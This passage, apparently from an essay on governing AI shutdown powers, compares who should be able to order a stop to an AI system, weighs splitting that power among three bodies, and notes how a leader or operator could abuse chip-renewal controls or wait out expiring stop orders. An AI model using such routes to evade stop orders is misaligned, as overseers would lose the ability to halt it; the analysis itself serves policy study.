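| Any one body | 0.1% | 14% |
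| Two of the three | 2.8% | 0.7% |
| All three | 27% | 0.01% |

A sensible compromise would let any one of the three bodies order a stop of a few days and require two to extend it. But dividing the power this way achieves little if one president appoints all three bodies or they all rely on the developer's account. Bodies that share power also need time to coordinate. When companies and internet authorities worked together against the Conficker worm from 2008, one participant recalled that the group could not force its members to do anything, because they would have quit.

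None of these limits would restrain a leader who ignored the courts. Chips that stop working unless their permission is renewed would help him, because he could disable his opponents' AI by refusing to renew it. Stop orders that expire would hinder him more, but they would also help an operator who wanted to wait out a justified stop.
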